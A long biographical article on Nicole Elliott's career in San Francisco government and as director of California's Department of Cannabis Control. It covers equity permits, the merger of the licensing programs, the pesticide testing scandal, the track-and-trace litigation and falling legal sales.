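# Nicole Elliott: her career from San Francisco City Hall to California's Department of Cannabis Control

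## San Francisco City Hall and the Office of Cannabis, 2009 to 2019

Nicole Elliott (some sources spell it "Elliot") is a California public official who worked for two San Francisco mayors, ran the city's first Office of Cannabis from 2017 to 2019, and then advised Governor Gavin Newsom on cannabis until 2021. She directed the state's Department of Cannabis Control, which licenses and regulates the legal trade, from July 2021 to the end of 2025. No record supports the claim that Newsom also made her his technology adviser in 2023.

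### From the budget office to the Board of Supervisors

Elliott worked at San Francisco City Hall before she moved into cannabis regulation. She grew up in Placer County and the Bay Area and earned a sociology degree at the University of San Francisco, after starting out in government and politics. In Cal Poly Humboldt's *E2*, a podcast interview from her years as state director, she singled out a student program at San Quentin State Prison, where she worked with prisoners serving life sentences. The program tried to reach new arrivals early so that fewer of them would reoffend after release. She told Danny King in *San Francisco Office of Cannabis' Nicole Elliott* that she took the cannabis job because she had seen racism in marijuana convictions at San Quentin and had no chance to address it at the time.

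In 2009 she became an intern for then-Mayor Newsom, working as an assistant in his budget office while tending bar on evenings and weekends. The internship turned into a job that paid less than the bar but came with health benefits.

In *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 7.13.21* (2021), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom listed the titles Elliott held next. Under Mayor Newsom, she was a policy assistant in the budget office, director of scheduling, and deputy liaison to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Under Ed Lee, who took over as mayor when Newsom became lieutenant governor, she directed appointments and later legislative and government affairs. Techwire reported in *Newsom Names 3 to Key Roles in GO-Biz, Energy Commission* that she made that change in 2014.

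Elliott's account of these years is mostly about learning how decisions get through a large government. In the budget office, she saw the whole city government up close. In the appointments job, she managed hundreds of volunteers on the commissions that help set policy for city departments. In legislative affairs, she carried the mayor's bills through the Board of Supervisors and managed the city's lobbying contracts in Sacramento and Washington. She told Cal Poly Humboldt that by 2017 she had worked in every layer of city government. She knew little about cannabis itself, and says she learned about it from growers, sellers and specialists once she was regulating them.

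### Proposition 64 and the two permissions

Proposition 64, the 2016 ballot measure that legalized recreational cannabis for adults 21 and over, passed with 57.1% of the vote statewide and 74.3% in San Francisco. Licensed sales were to start in January 2018.

California law let cities and counties zone cannabis businesses, add their own rules, or ban the trade, so a business needed both a state license and a local permit. By 2019, about two-thirds of the state's municipalities had chosen a ban, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office in *Cannabis in San Francisco* (2019). A city that wanted legal shops had to build its own permit system in about a year.

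Lee moved fast. The day after the vote he ordered the city's planning and public health directors to lead the drafting of local laws. The City and County of San Francisco, in the findings that open its cannabis code, dates the ordinance creating an Office of Cannabis to July 2017. (The office's own first report gives September 5 as the date. July fits better, since Elliott got the director's job in August.)

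### Six months to build an office

The City Administrator, Naomi Kelly, oversaw the new office and chose its director. Its budget of about $700,000 was enough for three positions, a website and some public outreach. The office was to run the permit process, handle complaints, develop policy, and act as the single point of contact for the state, local businesses and the public. Elliott left her post as Lee's liaison to the Board to run it. Marijuana Business Magazine (2017) gave her salary as $149,459.

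In a letter to department heads, quoted in Culture Magazine, Kelly praised Elliott's understanding of how the city worked and her relationships with the departments and commissions that would deal with cannabis. Kevin Reed, founder of the Green Cross dispensary, had questioned the need for the office. He wrote to the Board in May that it would add cost to a permit process that was already expensive and bureaucratic, and that small owners would feel it most. His objection had some force, since the health department already permitted the city's 38 medical dispensaries. But he didn't address the growers, manufacturers and delivery firms that had no local permit.

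Elliott began as project manager for the whole local program and says she had six months to get it through every layer of government. She told Comstock's, in its profile *Nicole Elliott*, that she spent nights at City Hall and that, in hindsight, it was incredible it all got done. The Board passed the two main ordinances in November 2017. One amended the planning code to bar new storefronts within 600 feet of a school or another cannabis store. The other, which took effect on January 5, 2018, set out who could get a permit and in what order.

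The order in which businesses could enter the legal market was contentious. Existing medical dispensaries could keep operating and sell to recreational customers under a temporary authorization. Growers, manufacturers, distributors and delivery services already operating in properly zoned places could get temporary permits. No other new businesses could enter until the city had dealt with applicants to its equity program, which was meant to help people harmed by past drug enforcement join the legal trade.

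The *Cannabis Equity Report* (2017), by the San Francisco Office of Cannabis, Human Rights Commission and Controller's Office, explains the reasoning behind that rule. They delivered it on November 1, while the Board was considering the permit law. The agencies found that Black residents made up about half of those arrested for cannabis in San Francisco around 2011, though they were 6% of the population in 2010. They also found that the legal industry was disproportionately white and male, and that money and real estate were major obstacles to entering it. They recommended giving equity applicants priority and rewarding established firms that took them on as partners, and the Board adopted both recommendations.

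They were more cautious about funding. They noted that Oakland and Los Angeles offered or planned to offer subsidized loans, but their main recommendation on capital was that the city push for banking services, particularly from credit unions.

### One applicant's path

Take a San Franciscan with a low income who went to the city's public schools and has an old cannabis arrest. To qualify, household assets had to fall below a set limit, and the applicant had to meet three of six tests:

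- a household income below 80% of the area median;
- five years in the city's public schools between 1971 and 2016;
- five years, in the same period, in a neighborhood where at least 17% of households were at or below the federal poverty level;
- a cannabis arrest or conviction in that period;
- a parent, sibling or child with such an arrest or conviction;
- the loss of a home in the city after 1995 through eviction, foreclosure or the end of a housing subsidy.

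This applicant meets the income, school and arrest criteria, but proving it can be hard. The school district keeps records for decades, but few people keep an eviction notice, and the Office of Cannabis thought this was why so few applicants qualified through lost housing. Collecting the documents could take weeks or months, and the person couldn't apply for a permit until that was done.

The help on offer was first place in the office's queue, a waiver of the initial application and permit fees, free legal advice through the local bar association, and introductions to "incubators", established businesses willing to provide free space or technical help for three years. There was no city grant or loan. The permit itself took seven steps:

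1. The applicant submits forms, company papers and proof of a right to occupy the premises.
2. The Office of Cannabis accepts the file and prepares it for a zoning check.
3. The Planning Department checks informally that the location allows that kind of business.
4. The office reviews the company's documents, including any agreements with investors, and the police run a background check.
5. For most applicants, the Planning Commission votes on the use of the land at a hearing.
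6. The applicant builds out the premises and the Department of Building Inspection approves the work. Depending on the business, Fire, Public Health, Police and the Mayor's Office of Disability may have to approve it too.
7. The office issues a permit, which the owner must renew every year.

The Office of Cannabis gave equity applicants first place in line, but every other department put them at the back. Because the application was tied to an address, an applicant might pay San Francisco commercial rent throughout the process with nothing to sell. The San Francisco Controller's Office thought these costs could easily reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

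Many applicants covered the rent by borrowing or by selling part of the business. The rules let outside investors hold up to 60% of an equity company, and large cannabis firms soon found that buying into one was quicker than becoming an incubator and waiting years for their own permit. Elliott saw the risk of sham ownership early. She says her office talked to Oakland and Los Angeles and began vetting ownership documents to make applicants show that the equity partner really held the share claimed. That seems a sensible safeguard, but it was slow work for a tiny staff. In August 2019, 53 of the 183 equity applications were in step four, the document review, more than at any other stage.

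### The Controller's findings

In a review published on December 5, 2019, the city's Controller, its financial auditor, reported 277 equity permit applications in the queue and no permanent permits. The 277 were business activities, such as retail or delivery, from 183 actual applications, of which 122 were moving forward, 19 were on hold, 33 had been withdrawn and 9 had been denied. The average applicant could expect to wait 18 to 24 months, and a new application would sit for at least six months before the office began processing it. One applicant complained to the Controller's staff that the program "was pitched as a head start on the industry". Meanwhile, 212 businesses had permission to operate, all of them dating from before legalization except for a few dispensaries already in the pipeline.

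Elliott had left by then. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced her move to the state in *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 2.14.19* (2019), ten months before the review came out and six months before the date of its figures. It is therefore unclear how much of the result is due to her work.

Equity applications opened in May 2018, about nine months before Elliott left. The Controller's staff estimated that even the best-prepared applicants would need 13 to 19 months. At that pace, no applicant could have received a permit before she left, whoever was in charge.

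The program's design is part of the explanation. The Board set the tests and the order of priority, and no ordinance gave equity applicants any priority at the other departments. There was a decent argument for letting equity applicants in first, because stores had to be 600 feet apart and whoever opened early would take the good sites. But priority still meant a long wait with rent due every month, which favored applicants with backers. Elliott shares some responsibility, since she managed the program's creation and her office co-wrote the report that identified capital as a barrier but did not make city loans a core recommendation.

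The mayor and the Board set the office's budget and so decided its staffing. The office had three employees in its first year, including Elliott, and six in its second. They verified applicants, wrote rules, inspected businesses that had been illegal until recently and built the application system. When the Outside Lands music festival got a cannabis permit in August 2019, they worked shifts all weekend to oversee it. The staff shortage also delayed fees that could have helped pay for more staff. Existing operators had brought in about $360,000 in fees in the first year, but the office expected none in the second, because equity applicants paid no initial fees and the law barred it from processing anyone else until their applications were processed. The San Francisco Controller's Office blamed the city as a whole for creating a complex system and then not funding the staff to run it. The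 staffing and fee figures support that explanation better than one that blames Elliott.

When Elliott left, Erich Pearson, who ran the SPARC dispensary, told the Bay Area Reporter that her team had been "delightful to work with". SaraMitra Payan, a former chair of the city's legalization task force who worked for another dispensary, the Apothecarium, praised her just as warmly. But both worked at dispensaries that were already open and could keep selling while the equity applicants waited.

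### What became of the program

San Francisco issued its first two equity permits on December 17, 2019, as Cannabis Business Times reported in *San Francisco Issues First Social Equity Cannabis Permits*. One went to Berner's on Haight, whose equity applicant, Shawn Richard, had partnered with the cannabis brand Cookies. Richard told Filter, in *Finally*, that "equity partners have to have some type of big funding."

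Elliott's successors, Marisa Rodriguez and then Nikesh Patel, were responsible for later progress. By the time Patel was appointed, the office had issued 41 equity permits and approved more than $5 million in grants, according to the City and County of San Francisco, in *Mayor Breed and City Administrator Chu announce appointment of Nikesh Patel*. The city had also begun giving priority to sole proprietors, the group the Controller's staff had thought least likely to survive the wait. Later managers therefore changed the program's design, and they had grant money that Elliott never had, much of it from the state.

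Even so, the pace stayed slow. The *Cannabis Equity Grants Program for Local Jurisdictions Annual Report to the Legislature* (2026), from the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz), lists 459 verified equity applicants and 48 equity licensees in San Francisco at the end of 2025, compared with 37 licensees outside the program. By then the state had awarded the city about $18.4 million in equity grants over six fiscal years, and the city had spent about $15 million of it.

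The city reported 132 equity businesses to GO-Biz. In half of them (66), the equity partner owned between 40% and 49% of the business, and in 39 the partner owned all of it. The legal minimum is 40%, and only for a partner who is also chief executive.

Applicants who got a permit entered a crowded market. In 2019, the Controller's staff warned that 133 of the proposed equity businesses were storefronts, when the city had 37, and suggested a moratorium on new storefront applications. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2023) later barred new retail applications until the end of 2027. By July 2026 the city had issued 79 retail permits, of which 66 were active earlier that year. KQED reported in *San Francisco Approves Cannabis Cafés, a First for the Bay Area* that David Goldman, a local cannabis advocate, had counted 23 closed storefronts and 21 closed delivery services.

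## Advising the governor and forming one state cannabis agency, 2019 to 2021

On February 14, 2019, Newsom appointed Elliott Senior Advisor on Cannabis at GO-Biz, the state office that promotes business and jobs. The job paid $150,000 and did not require Senate confirmation. In *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.22.26* (2026), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom placed the job in the governor's own office, but the notices from 2019 and 2021 both put it at GO-Biz. Her husband, Jason, was Newsom's director of executive branch affairs, according to the Bay Area Reporter.

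Elliott advised the governor on policy and served as his contact with the industry, while three state programs handled licensing and discipline. The trade news site MJBizDaily reported in *'Long process that is nowhere near perfect'* (2019) that she spent her first months traveling the state to meet people in the trade and working on legislation.

### The governor's three priorities

In that interview, published in August 2019, Elliott said Newsom had three priorities: access to licenses, enforcement and equity. He wanted more businesses to get and keep licenses, and he wanted agencies to use their enforcement resources efficiently and with some thought about the outcome. He also wanted to support both individual equity applicants and the communities that past drug policy had damaged.

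Elliott told MJBizDaily that barriers to entry had to come down, "Period. Full stop." She added that bureaucracy is hard to undo once it exists, so she would start by looking for things to trim in the licensing process and state regulations. MJBizDaily also asked whether Newsom would press more cities and counties to allow cannabis businesses, but her published answer did not address that. This was a large gap, because simpler state paperwork would not let shops open in the many places with local bans.

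Newsom had spoken of five to seven years for the first stage of the move from an old, unregulated market to a legal one. Elliott counted August 2019 as month 20, which would put the end of that stage between early 2023 and early 2025.

She said more about enforcement in the interview's second part, *'High-level' criminality focus in fight against illicit MJ market* (2019). Growers in Northern California resented raids backed by National Guard helicopters, and she had gone north to ask licensed growers whether enforcement and legal cultivation could coexist. She said the state would aim its criminal cases at environmental damage and high-level crime. It would also support local governments that preferred to use local abatement orders against small growers, including those who could not afford a license. She disagreed with people who wanted no enforcement.

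At that point she also said the administration had no interest in lowering cannabis taxes, though it might restructure them. By October 2021 she was more encouraging, telling an industry gathering run by the cannabis company Meadow that Newsom was receptive to tax reform but that the Legislature would have to pass it.

### What Assembly Bill 97 changed

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 97 on July 1, 2019. It dealt with all three priorities, but its most important provisions concerned provisional licenses.

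The Legislature had created provisional licenses in 2018 because annual licenses were taking too long, as MJBizDaily explained in *California approves bill to extend provisional permits, curtail illicit cannabis firms* (2019). To get an annual license, a business had to show that it had complied with, or was exempt from, the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires a review of a project's environmental effects. A business could get a provisional license just by showing that compliance was underway.

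In *Assembly Bill No. 97* (2019), the California Legislature stopped requiring applicants for a provisional license to have held a temporary license for the same site and activity. It also let agencies renew the 12-month provisional licenses and extended the scheme to January 1, 2022. The agencies' power to issue new provisional licenses had been due to end on January 1, 2020. At each renewal, the agency had to list what the business still lacked. It could suspend or revoke the license if the holder was not actively working toward an annual one.

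The bill also let the licensing agencies fine a license holder up to $5,000 per violation and an unlicensed operator up to $30,000. Each day counted as a separate violation. Anyone cited had 30 days to ask for a hearing.

Cities and counties could now use state grants to design an equity program, including a study of who had been harmed. Previously, the money was for helping people in existing programs. The state could also let GO-Biz, where Elliott worked, run the grants.

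It is hard to know how much of this was her doing. MJBizDaily named AB 97 as one of the bills she worked on, and she said the bill reflected the governor's priorities. But it was a budget committee's bill, and she had been in the job less than five months when Newsom signed it.

### Three programs become one

Consider a company that grew cannabis, turned it into edibles and sold them in its own store. It needed licenses from three parts of the state government:

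- the Department of Food and Agriculture's CalCannabis division for growing (this division also ran track and trace, the system that records legal cannabis from plant to sale);
- the Department of Public Health's Manufactured Cannabis Safety Branch for making the edibles;
- the Department of Consumer Affairs' Bureau of Cannabis Control for the store. The bureau also licensed distributors, testing laboratories and event organizers.

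Each program had its own regulations and procedures. The law firm Arent Fox pointed out in *California Considers Move to Consolidate Cannabis Licensing Authorities* that information one agency accepted might not satisfy another, and that processing times varied a lot. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office observed in *The 2021-22 Budget* (2021) that without a lead agency, it was hard for the Legislature to know whom to hold accountable.

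According to Comstock's, Elliott advised Newsom to merge the programs and did not at first picture herself as the director. Arent Fox noted that experienced regulators in other states had already warned California about splitting the work.

The heads of the three programs announced the plan, with a target of July 2021, in a January 10, 2020 notice that Cannabis Law Report (2020) reprinted. A month later the Legislative Analyst's Office, in *The 2020-21 Budget* (2020), said the concept made sense but that the administration had supplied no details. COVID-19 delayed the proposal, according to Jennifer McGrath's *AB 214 Budget Act of 2021*, and Newsom brought it back in his next budget. The analysts then recommended approving it but funding it for only three years, because the new agency's workload was still uncertain.

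*Assembly Bill No. 141* (2021), which Newsom signed on July 12, created the Department of Cannabis Control (DCC) under a single director. Existing licenses and pending applications transferred automatically, so businesses did not have to reapply. In its launch announcement, the DCC credited 18 months of work by officials from more than 10 agencies. Elliott told Brian Beckley of Marijuana Venture that staff had put in thousands of hours on top of their existing jobs.

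Some cannabis programs stayed outside the new department. Food and Agriculture kept the program that certifies where cannabis was grown, and Public Health kept the medical marijuana identification cards. Each also kept its own version of organic certification. GO-Biz took full charge of the equity grants, and the state's tax department still collected cannabis taxes. Cannabis businesses now had one state licensing agency but still needed local permits.

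### The department she took over

Newsom appointed Elliott director on July 13, 2021, at a salary of $204,929. He chose some of her senior staff from the old programs. Rasha Salama, the chief deputy, came from Public Health, and Tamara Colson, a deputy director, came from the Bureau of Cannabis Control. Eugene Hillsman, who had been Elliott's deputy in San Francisco, took charge of equity and inclusion.

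The directorship required Senate confirmation. In August 2021, MJBizDaily's *California completes marijuana regulatory agency merger; new cannabis czar takes over* (2021) wrongly described Elliott as already confirmed. Her hearing was on March 30, 2022, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Agenda* (2022). Cannabis Business Times's *California Confirms New Director of Department of Cannabis Control* gives that day as the date of her confirmation and reports a unanimous Senate vote of 34 to 0. But a vote of that size must have taken place on the Senate floor rather than in the committee, and the article doesn't date it separately.

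The new department had nearly 400 employees and a budget of $154.3 million. Newsom's January proposal had provided for 621 positions, so more than a third of the planned jobs may have been empty when the department opened. The department used three software platforms for licensing. Elliott wanted to combine them but expected her larger projects to take several years. In 2022 the DCC was still seeking money to assess a unified system, as part of a $13.7 million request, according to Industry Insider.

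The department merged the regulations faster, combining the three sets into one through emergency rulemaking by October 2021. Elliott told the Meadow gathering that the public had five days to comment and sent in more than 200 sets of comments, which her staff reviewed in two days. State law limited this first round to consolidating and clarifying the rules, so many of the complaints she heard, including those about fees, had to wait.

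### Provisional licenses and the $100 million

The largest problem was the number of businesses without annual licenses. In August 2021 Elliott told Marisa Lagos, in *Help legal cannabis growers and sellers navigate complicated red tape* (2021), that about 82% of the state's cannabis businesses were operating on provisional licenses. In state figures from the same month, 75% of licenses were provisional (8,649 provisional and 2,834 annual). The percentages may differ because one is based on a count of businesses and the other on a count of licenses.

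AB 141 set a timetable for ending provisional licenses. It barred the DCC from issuing new ones after June 30, 2022, and from renewing any after January 1, 2025. None would be valid after January 1, 2026. Retailers in local equity programs are an exception and can get new provisional licenses until 2031. The department kept issuing other provisional licenses through September 2022, which added to the backlog.

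To help businesses move from provisional to annual licenses faster, the Legislature provided $100 million. Of that, $95 million was for 17 cities and counties with about two-thirds of the provisional licenses, and up to $5 million was for the DCC to administer the grants. A business had to meet local requirements before it could get its annual license, so the money was meant for needs such as permit staff, environmental reviews and water conservation.

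Elliott promised the Meadow audience "pretty robust oversight" of the grant program. She said the state auditor would check it every year, teams of DCC staff would follow progress, and the department could take back money that local governments misused. LA Weekly reported that she praised the recipients' "innovative approaches" when the DCC awarded the grants in January 2022. The department had paid out 80% of each award by the end of April.

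The DCC's oversight of the grant program was poor at first. The California State Auditor found in *Cannabis Business Licensing* (2024) that the DCC had approved some grant agreements without goals and had not asked for documents that would have revealed improper spending. Two employees ran the program part-time. In 2022, the program's first year, the 17 local governments moved about 530 licenses from provisional to annual, no faster than the year before. Three of them waited more than 100 days for the DCC to decide on changes to their grant agreements.

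The auditor had written to Elliott about these problems in July 2023. The department fixed some of them and later increased its grant staff to six. It said its first attempts to get approval for more staff had failed. This partly excuses the department, but it had also spent only $350,000 of the $5 million it had for administration.

Licensing results then improved. In its last audit, *Cannabis Business Licensing* (2025), the California State Auditor counted fewer than 300 provisional licenses in the 17 places on June 30, 2025, down from more than 4,600 in January 2023. The count in Los Angeles fell from 951 to 113 in one year, although the auditor had projected that the city would still have 938 at the start of 2026.

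The audit's figures show that about 2,900 provisional licenses became annual ones over those two and a half years, while roughly 1,400 others expired, merged or ended in some other way. Monterey County told the DCC that most of its original provisional license holders were no longer in business, a sign of the market's later decline.

It's also unclear how much the grants helped. The auditor could not say how much of the success was due to them, and the results that local governments reported to the Department of Cannabis Control for its *Local Jurisdiction Assistance Grant Program* page give good reason for doubt:

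| Local government | Grant money spent | Money returned | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $17.4 million | $0.4 million | More than 1,000 of 1,180 licenses converted |
| Mendocino County | $15.1 million | $2.4 million | 575 annual licenses issued; 16 of 608 provisional licenses left |
| Oakland | $4.5 million | $3.4 million | 24 of 123 licenses converted |
| Nevada County | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | All 137 licenses converted |

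Nevada County converted every license with very little of the money, while Oakland spent forty times as much and converted a fifth of its licenses. Oakland's equity businesses were short of capital, and the DCC refused to let the city spend grant money on their rent, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Long Beach returned its entire $3.1 million payment, although it had hired staff and contractors for the work. It blamed changing reporting requirements and the DCC's narrow reading of what the grant allowed.

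As of December 2026, the DCC had published final figures for 16 of the 17 grant recipients. They had received $65.4 million, spent $45 million and returned $20.4 million. Humboldt County's $18.6 million was still unsettled. The county had passed much of its grant on to cannabis businesses, including some that already had annual licenses, for water storage and renewable energy. The DCC defended this by arguing that a business that failed to meet local requirements would lose its annual license. The auditor disagreed, and the county's planning director had acknowledged that the county never intended the money to move businesses from provisional to annual licenses.

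## Directing the Department of Cannabis Control, 2021 to 2025

As director, Elliott had to move businesses onto annual licenses, keep unsafe cannabis out of stores, and stop licensed companies from supplying the illegal market. The most damaging criticism of her concerned the last two duties.

### Private labs and the companies that pay them

Before a batch of legal cannabis can reach a California store, one of roughly three dozen private labs licensed by the DCC must test a sample for potency, mold, heavy metals, solvents and 66 pesticides. If the sample passes, the lab uploads a certificate to the track-and-trace system and the distributor can ship the batch. If it fails, the producer can dilute the batch or turn it into edibles, which have looser limits. If the batch fails again, the producer must destroy it.

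Cannabis companies pay for these tests, so they have a reason to look for lenient labs. A high figure for THC, the main intoxicant, helps sell the product, and a company can lose a whole batch to a failed pesticide test. Track and trace let a distributor take several samples from one batch, send them to different labs and use the best certificate. The department described this practice, known as "lab shopping", in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026), which proposed rules against it after Elliott had left. Strict labs with expensive equipment had long complained of losing customers.

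### The pesticide investigation

In June 2024, the Los Angeles Times and the newsletter WeedWeek published *The dirty secret of California's legal weed*. Their reporters bought 42 legal products from stores and sent them to private labs. Twenty-five contained pesticides above either the state's limits or federal standards for tobacco. Some of the 25 may not have broken any state testing rule, because the state didn't test for every chemical the labs found. Sixteen products contained pymetrozine, an insecticide linked to liver cancer that was not on the state's list of 66 pesticides. The reporters chose some products because of earlier complaints, so the results don't mean that 60% of all legal cannabis was contaminated.

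Even without that percentage, the department's handling of complaints supports the case against it. Josh Swider, who runs Infinite Chemical Analysis Labs, sent the department 77 complaints about contaminated products between October 2023 and May 2024. The department took 41 days after one of his complaints to announce its first pesticide recall. It announced a second in January, when the product had nearly sold out. From late February its staff bought products on Swider's lists, but the department's own lab could test only for potency and mold, so the products sat in storage for months. Rival labs accused Swider of seeking a competitive edge and of spiking samples, but two other labs that tested products for the reporters confirmed his findings.

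Elliott did not create the weak pesticide list. State toxicologists had proposed banning 42 chemicals outright from inhaled cannabis in 2017, and the state cut that number to 21 after the industry raised concerns about testing costs and lab capacity. But the Los Angeles Times found that pesticide regulators had repeatedly asked for an update, and had appealed directly to Elliott before she became director, when she was the governor's cannabis adviser. Because of that early appeal, this is probably the most serious criticism of Elliott personally. In January 2024 the department said it was working on an update, but by September it still hadn't changed the list.

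Meanwhile, the department was running a $5 million advertising campaign that promoted legal cannabis as safe and tested. Elliott declined to be interviewed for the investigation, and her press office said the department assessed complaints swiftly. She told an industry group that her "North Star" was doing what was best for consumers and the public.

### More recalls, and a failed case against a lab

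Enforcement rose sharply in 2024. The department had issued four recalls in 2023, all voluntary. *Department of Cannabis Control improves consumer protection in 2024* reports 63 recalls in 2024, covering 259 products. The department also issued 481 embargoes, which keep products off the market during an investigation, and took 366 disciplinary actions, 21 of them against labs.

The department told CRB Monitor (2024) that the increase reflected its growing maturity and its efforts to fill open positions. That is plausible, since the agency opened with many vacancies. But press attention probably contributed too, because the first wave of recalls came in January 2024, just as the reporters began asking questions.

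The 2024 recalls removed almost 25,000 units from stores, while complaints from private labs suggested some contamination in more than 250,000 vapes and pre-rolled joints. The embargoes stopped hundreds of thousands of products, though the department didn't say how many were contaminated with pesticides. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Faced with a pesticide scandal, cannabis regulators dodge mandates* (2024) that early vape recalls named a single insecticide, although private labs had found as many as nine other pesticides. Its December follow-up, *New tests find 'hidden' pesticides in more California weed brands* (2024), found unmonitored pesticides in half of the vapes tested, a problem that more recalls could not solve while the list of monitored pesticides stayed the same.

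A bill to require random testing of products already in stores died in September 2024 after the department told negotiators that it already did such testing. The department declined to release records showing how much it did.

At least one case in the crackdown on labs was weak. In April 2025 the department suspended BelCosta Labs, one of the busiest in the state, alleging inflated potency results and fraudulent pesticide and mold tests. In July 2026 an administrative law judge found that the department had not proved those charges and called its actions "unduly punitive", as MJBizDaily reported in *California cannabis regulators' fraud case against testing lab unravels* (2026). A department employee had put samples in a non-sterile bag and driven them to a police station, where they spent 25 days in a locker without temperature control. Heat can change THC levels, and poor handling can introduce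 mold.

The judge upheld some lesser violations and ordered a probationary license for BelCosta. The department had 100 days to accept, change or reject the order. The lab had already sold its equipment, and its chief executive said it would probably never reopen.

### The whistleblower suit

Tanisha Bogans ran the department's laboratory division from December 2022 until the department fired her in January 2024. She sued that September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California legal weed industry in tumult after Times pesticide investigation* (2024). Bogans alleges that Elliott failed for months to disclose complaints about fraudulent labs and reacted with "hostility and accusations" when Bogans reported more of them.

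She also alleges that Rasha Salama, Elliott's chief deputy, reprimanded her for contacting law enforcement about a tip that licensed products contained fentanyl. She says the department fired her the day after she asked for contacts at other agencies so she could refer the pesticide complaints to them. The defendant in *Tanisha Bogans v. California Department of Cannabis Control* is the department, not Elliott.

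The department gave a different reason for the firing in an October 2024 court filing. It accused Bogans of living and working in Arizona without permission while claiming to live in California, and said her staff had reported that she failed to visit the lab in person (Casacchia, 2024, *California marijuana lab official fired for violations, not whistleblowing, state says*). Even if these accusations are true, her complaints could still have been the real reason for the firing. The department asked for a jury trial. No verdict or settlement appears to have become public, so the claims on both sides remain unproven.

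Three days after Bogans sued, Elliott told staff that Salama was leaving. She called Salama her "closest partner" and gave no reason for the departure.

### Illegal supply and the tracking system

The illegal market was far larger than the legal one. In its *California Cannabis Market Report 2024* (2025), the department estimated that unlicensed growers produced 11.4 million pounds of cannabis a year and licensed growers 1.4 million. Californians consumed 3.8 million pounds, of which about 2.4 million came from unlicensed sources. Much of the remaining illegal production, roughly 9 million pounds, presumably went to other states, and better legal stores in California would do little to reduce those shipments.

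The department led a state task force against illegal cannabis. In 2024, the task force seized 154,000 pounds, destroyed 236,000 plants and made 35 arrests, according to *Task force's highlights include millions of pieces of illegal cannabis packaging*. The weight seized was about 1.4% of estimated unlicensed production. This share understates total enforcement because it excludes the destroyed plants and raids by other agencies. *Department of Cannabis Control Announces Q1 2025 Efforts Focusing on Consumer Safety* (2025) reports that the department seized another 71,220 pounds in the first quarter of 2025, which it valued at about $152 million.

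Raids mostly deal with unlicensed operators, while track and trace is supposed to catch license holders who sell illegally. Every plant gets a unique code, and both the sender and the recipient record each shipment. If a farm records sending 100 pounds to a distributor, the same amount should appear in the distributor's inventory. If some is missing, someone may have diverted it.

But dishonest distributors found a way to hide the gap. A distributor could record a shipment to a business it had never dealt with. That business would reject the shipment, since nothing had arrived, but the cannabis didn't return to the sender's inventory unless the sender accepted it back. The distributor could then sell it illegally, and if police stopped the truck, the driver had a shipping document to show them. In another version, the distributor received cannabis from a farm, never accepted it in the system,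 and claimed it hadn't arrived.

One remedy is to require the recipient and the transporter to approve a shipment before the sender can create the document. The department announced such a rule while Elliott was director. Brosnan's *CA Regulator Pulls Challenged Track and Trace Rule* reports that the department withdrew it after a distributor, Kiva Sales & Service, challenged it as an "underground regulation", meaning one adopted without the required public process. The department proposed the change again through formal rulemaking in 2026, so skipping that process the first time left a known loophole open for longer.

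State law requires the tracking database to flag irregularities for investigation. In 2021 the parent company of the Catalyst dispensary chain sued the department, arguing that the database didn't do this and that "burner distributors" were using their licenses to move legal cannabis into the illegal market. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in August 2023.

The department argued that its staff produced reports on irregular activity by hand. In December 2025 Judge Lee Gabriel ruled that the track-and-trace database "fails to comply" with the law, according to GreenState's *Newsom's pot regulator faces stunning court loss in cannabis trafficking case*. The state had spent more than $100 million on the database. A department spokesperson said the department was proud of track and trace, which had "already driven a significant surge in compliance and enforcement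 actions."

The final judgment, in August 2026, gave the department six months to define an irregularity by objective criteria, according to a summary by Catalyst's lawyer that Cannabis Industry Journal reported in *California Court Orders DCC to Overhaul Cannabis Track-and-Trace System* (2026). Elliott had inherited the system from the Department of Food and Agriculture, but she had more than two years after the appeals ruling to fix it. Catalyst's chief executive, Elliot Lewis, also says he offered to settle in return for minor changes. The judgment doesn't establish how much cannabis the burner distributors diverted.

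### Falling sales

Legal sales fell during most of Elliott's tenure, but the size of the drop depends on whether the measure is "taxable sales," which include items such as rolling papers and T-shirts, or a narrower series that counts only cannabis. The table's figures for the earlier years come from The Marijuana Herald's *California Marijuana Stores Generated $6 Billion in Taxes* (2024), and those for the later years come from MJBizDaily's *California cannabis sales dip below $4 billion amid tax turmoil* and *California cannabis sales tumbled after tax hike, data shows*.

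| Year | Taxable sales | Cannabis only |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.8 billion | |
| 2022 | $5.4 billion | |
| 2023 | $5.2 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2024 | $4.9 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2025 | $4.8 billion | Just under $4 billion |

Taxable sales fell about 15% between 2021 and 2024, partly because prices dropped. The average price of an eighth of an ounce of flower fell from $35.23 in the third quarter of 2020 to $23.80 in the second quarter of 2023, Cannabis Business Times reported. Licensed growers had harvested a record 40.6 million plants in 2021, 61% more than the year before. The end of the pandemic boom also hurt sales, as Kopytoff (2023) noted in *Legal cannabis sales are on a bad trip*.

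The department's market report nevertheless described the licensed market as growing. Licensed production, measured in pounds, did rise 11.8% in 2024 and more than 70% from 2020. But stores depend on revenue, and Green Market Report, in *California's fourth-quarter cannabis sales hit lowest point since 2020*, contrasted the "rosy" report with the worst sales quarter in nearly five years. The department should have given the fall in sales more weight.

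Elliott had no power over cannabis taxes. In 2022 the Legislature abolished the tax on growers and provided for a later increase in the retail excise tax, which rose from 15% to 19% in July 2025. Newsom then signed a bill that returned it to 15% that October, until at least 2028. In Industry Insider, the department described its part in the 2022 reform as "amplifying licensees' voices". Elliott also could not overrule local bans. She called places without legal stores "cannabis deserts" and considered them the greatest constraint on the market's expansion.

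Hemp products containing THC also competed with licensed cannabis. The Department of Public Health, not Elliott's department, issued the 2024 emergency rules that banned nearly all of them. The hemp industry sued Public Health, and a judge declined to pause the ban.

Elliott's department controlled licensing, product safety and the policing of license holders. Failures in these areas may well have driven some customers away from legal stores, since safety was one of those stores' main advantages over illegal sellers. But sales had been falling for more than two years before the pesticide investigation came out, so the scandal can't explain most of the decline.

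### Simplifying the cultivation rules

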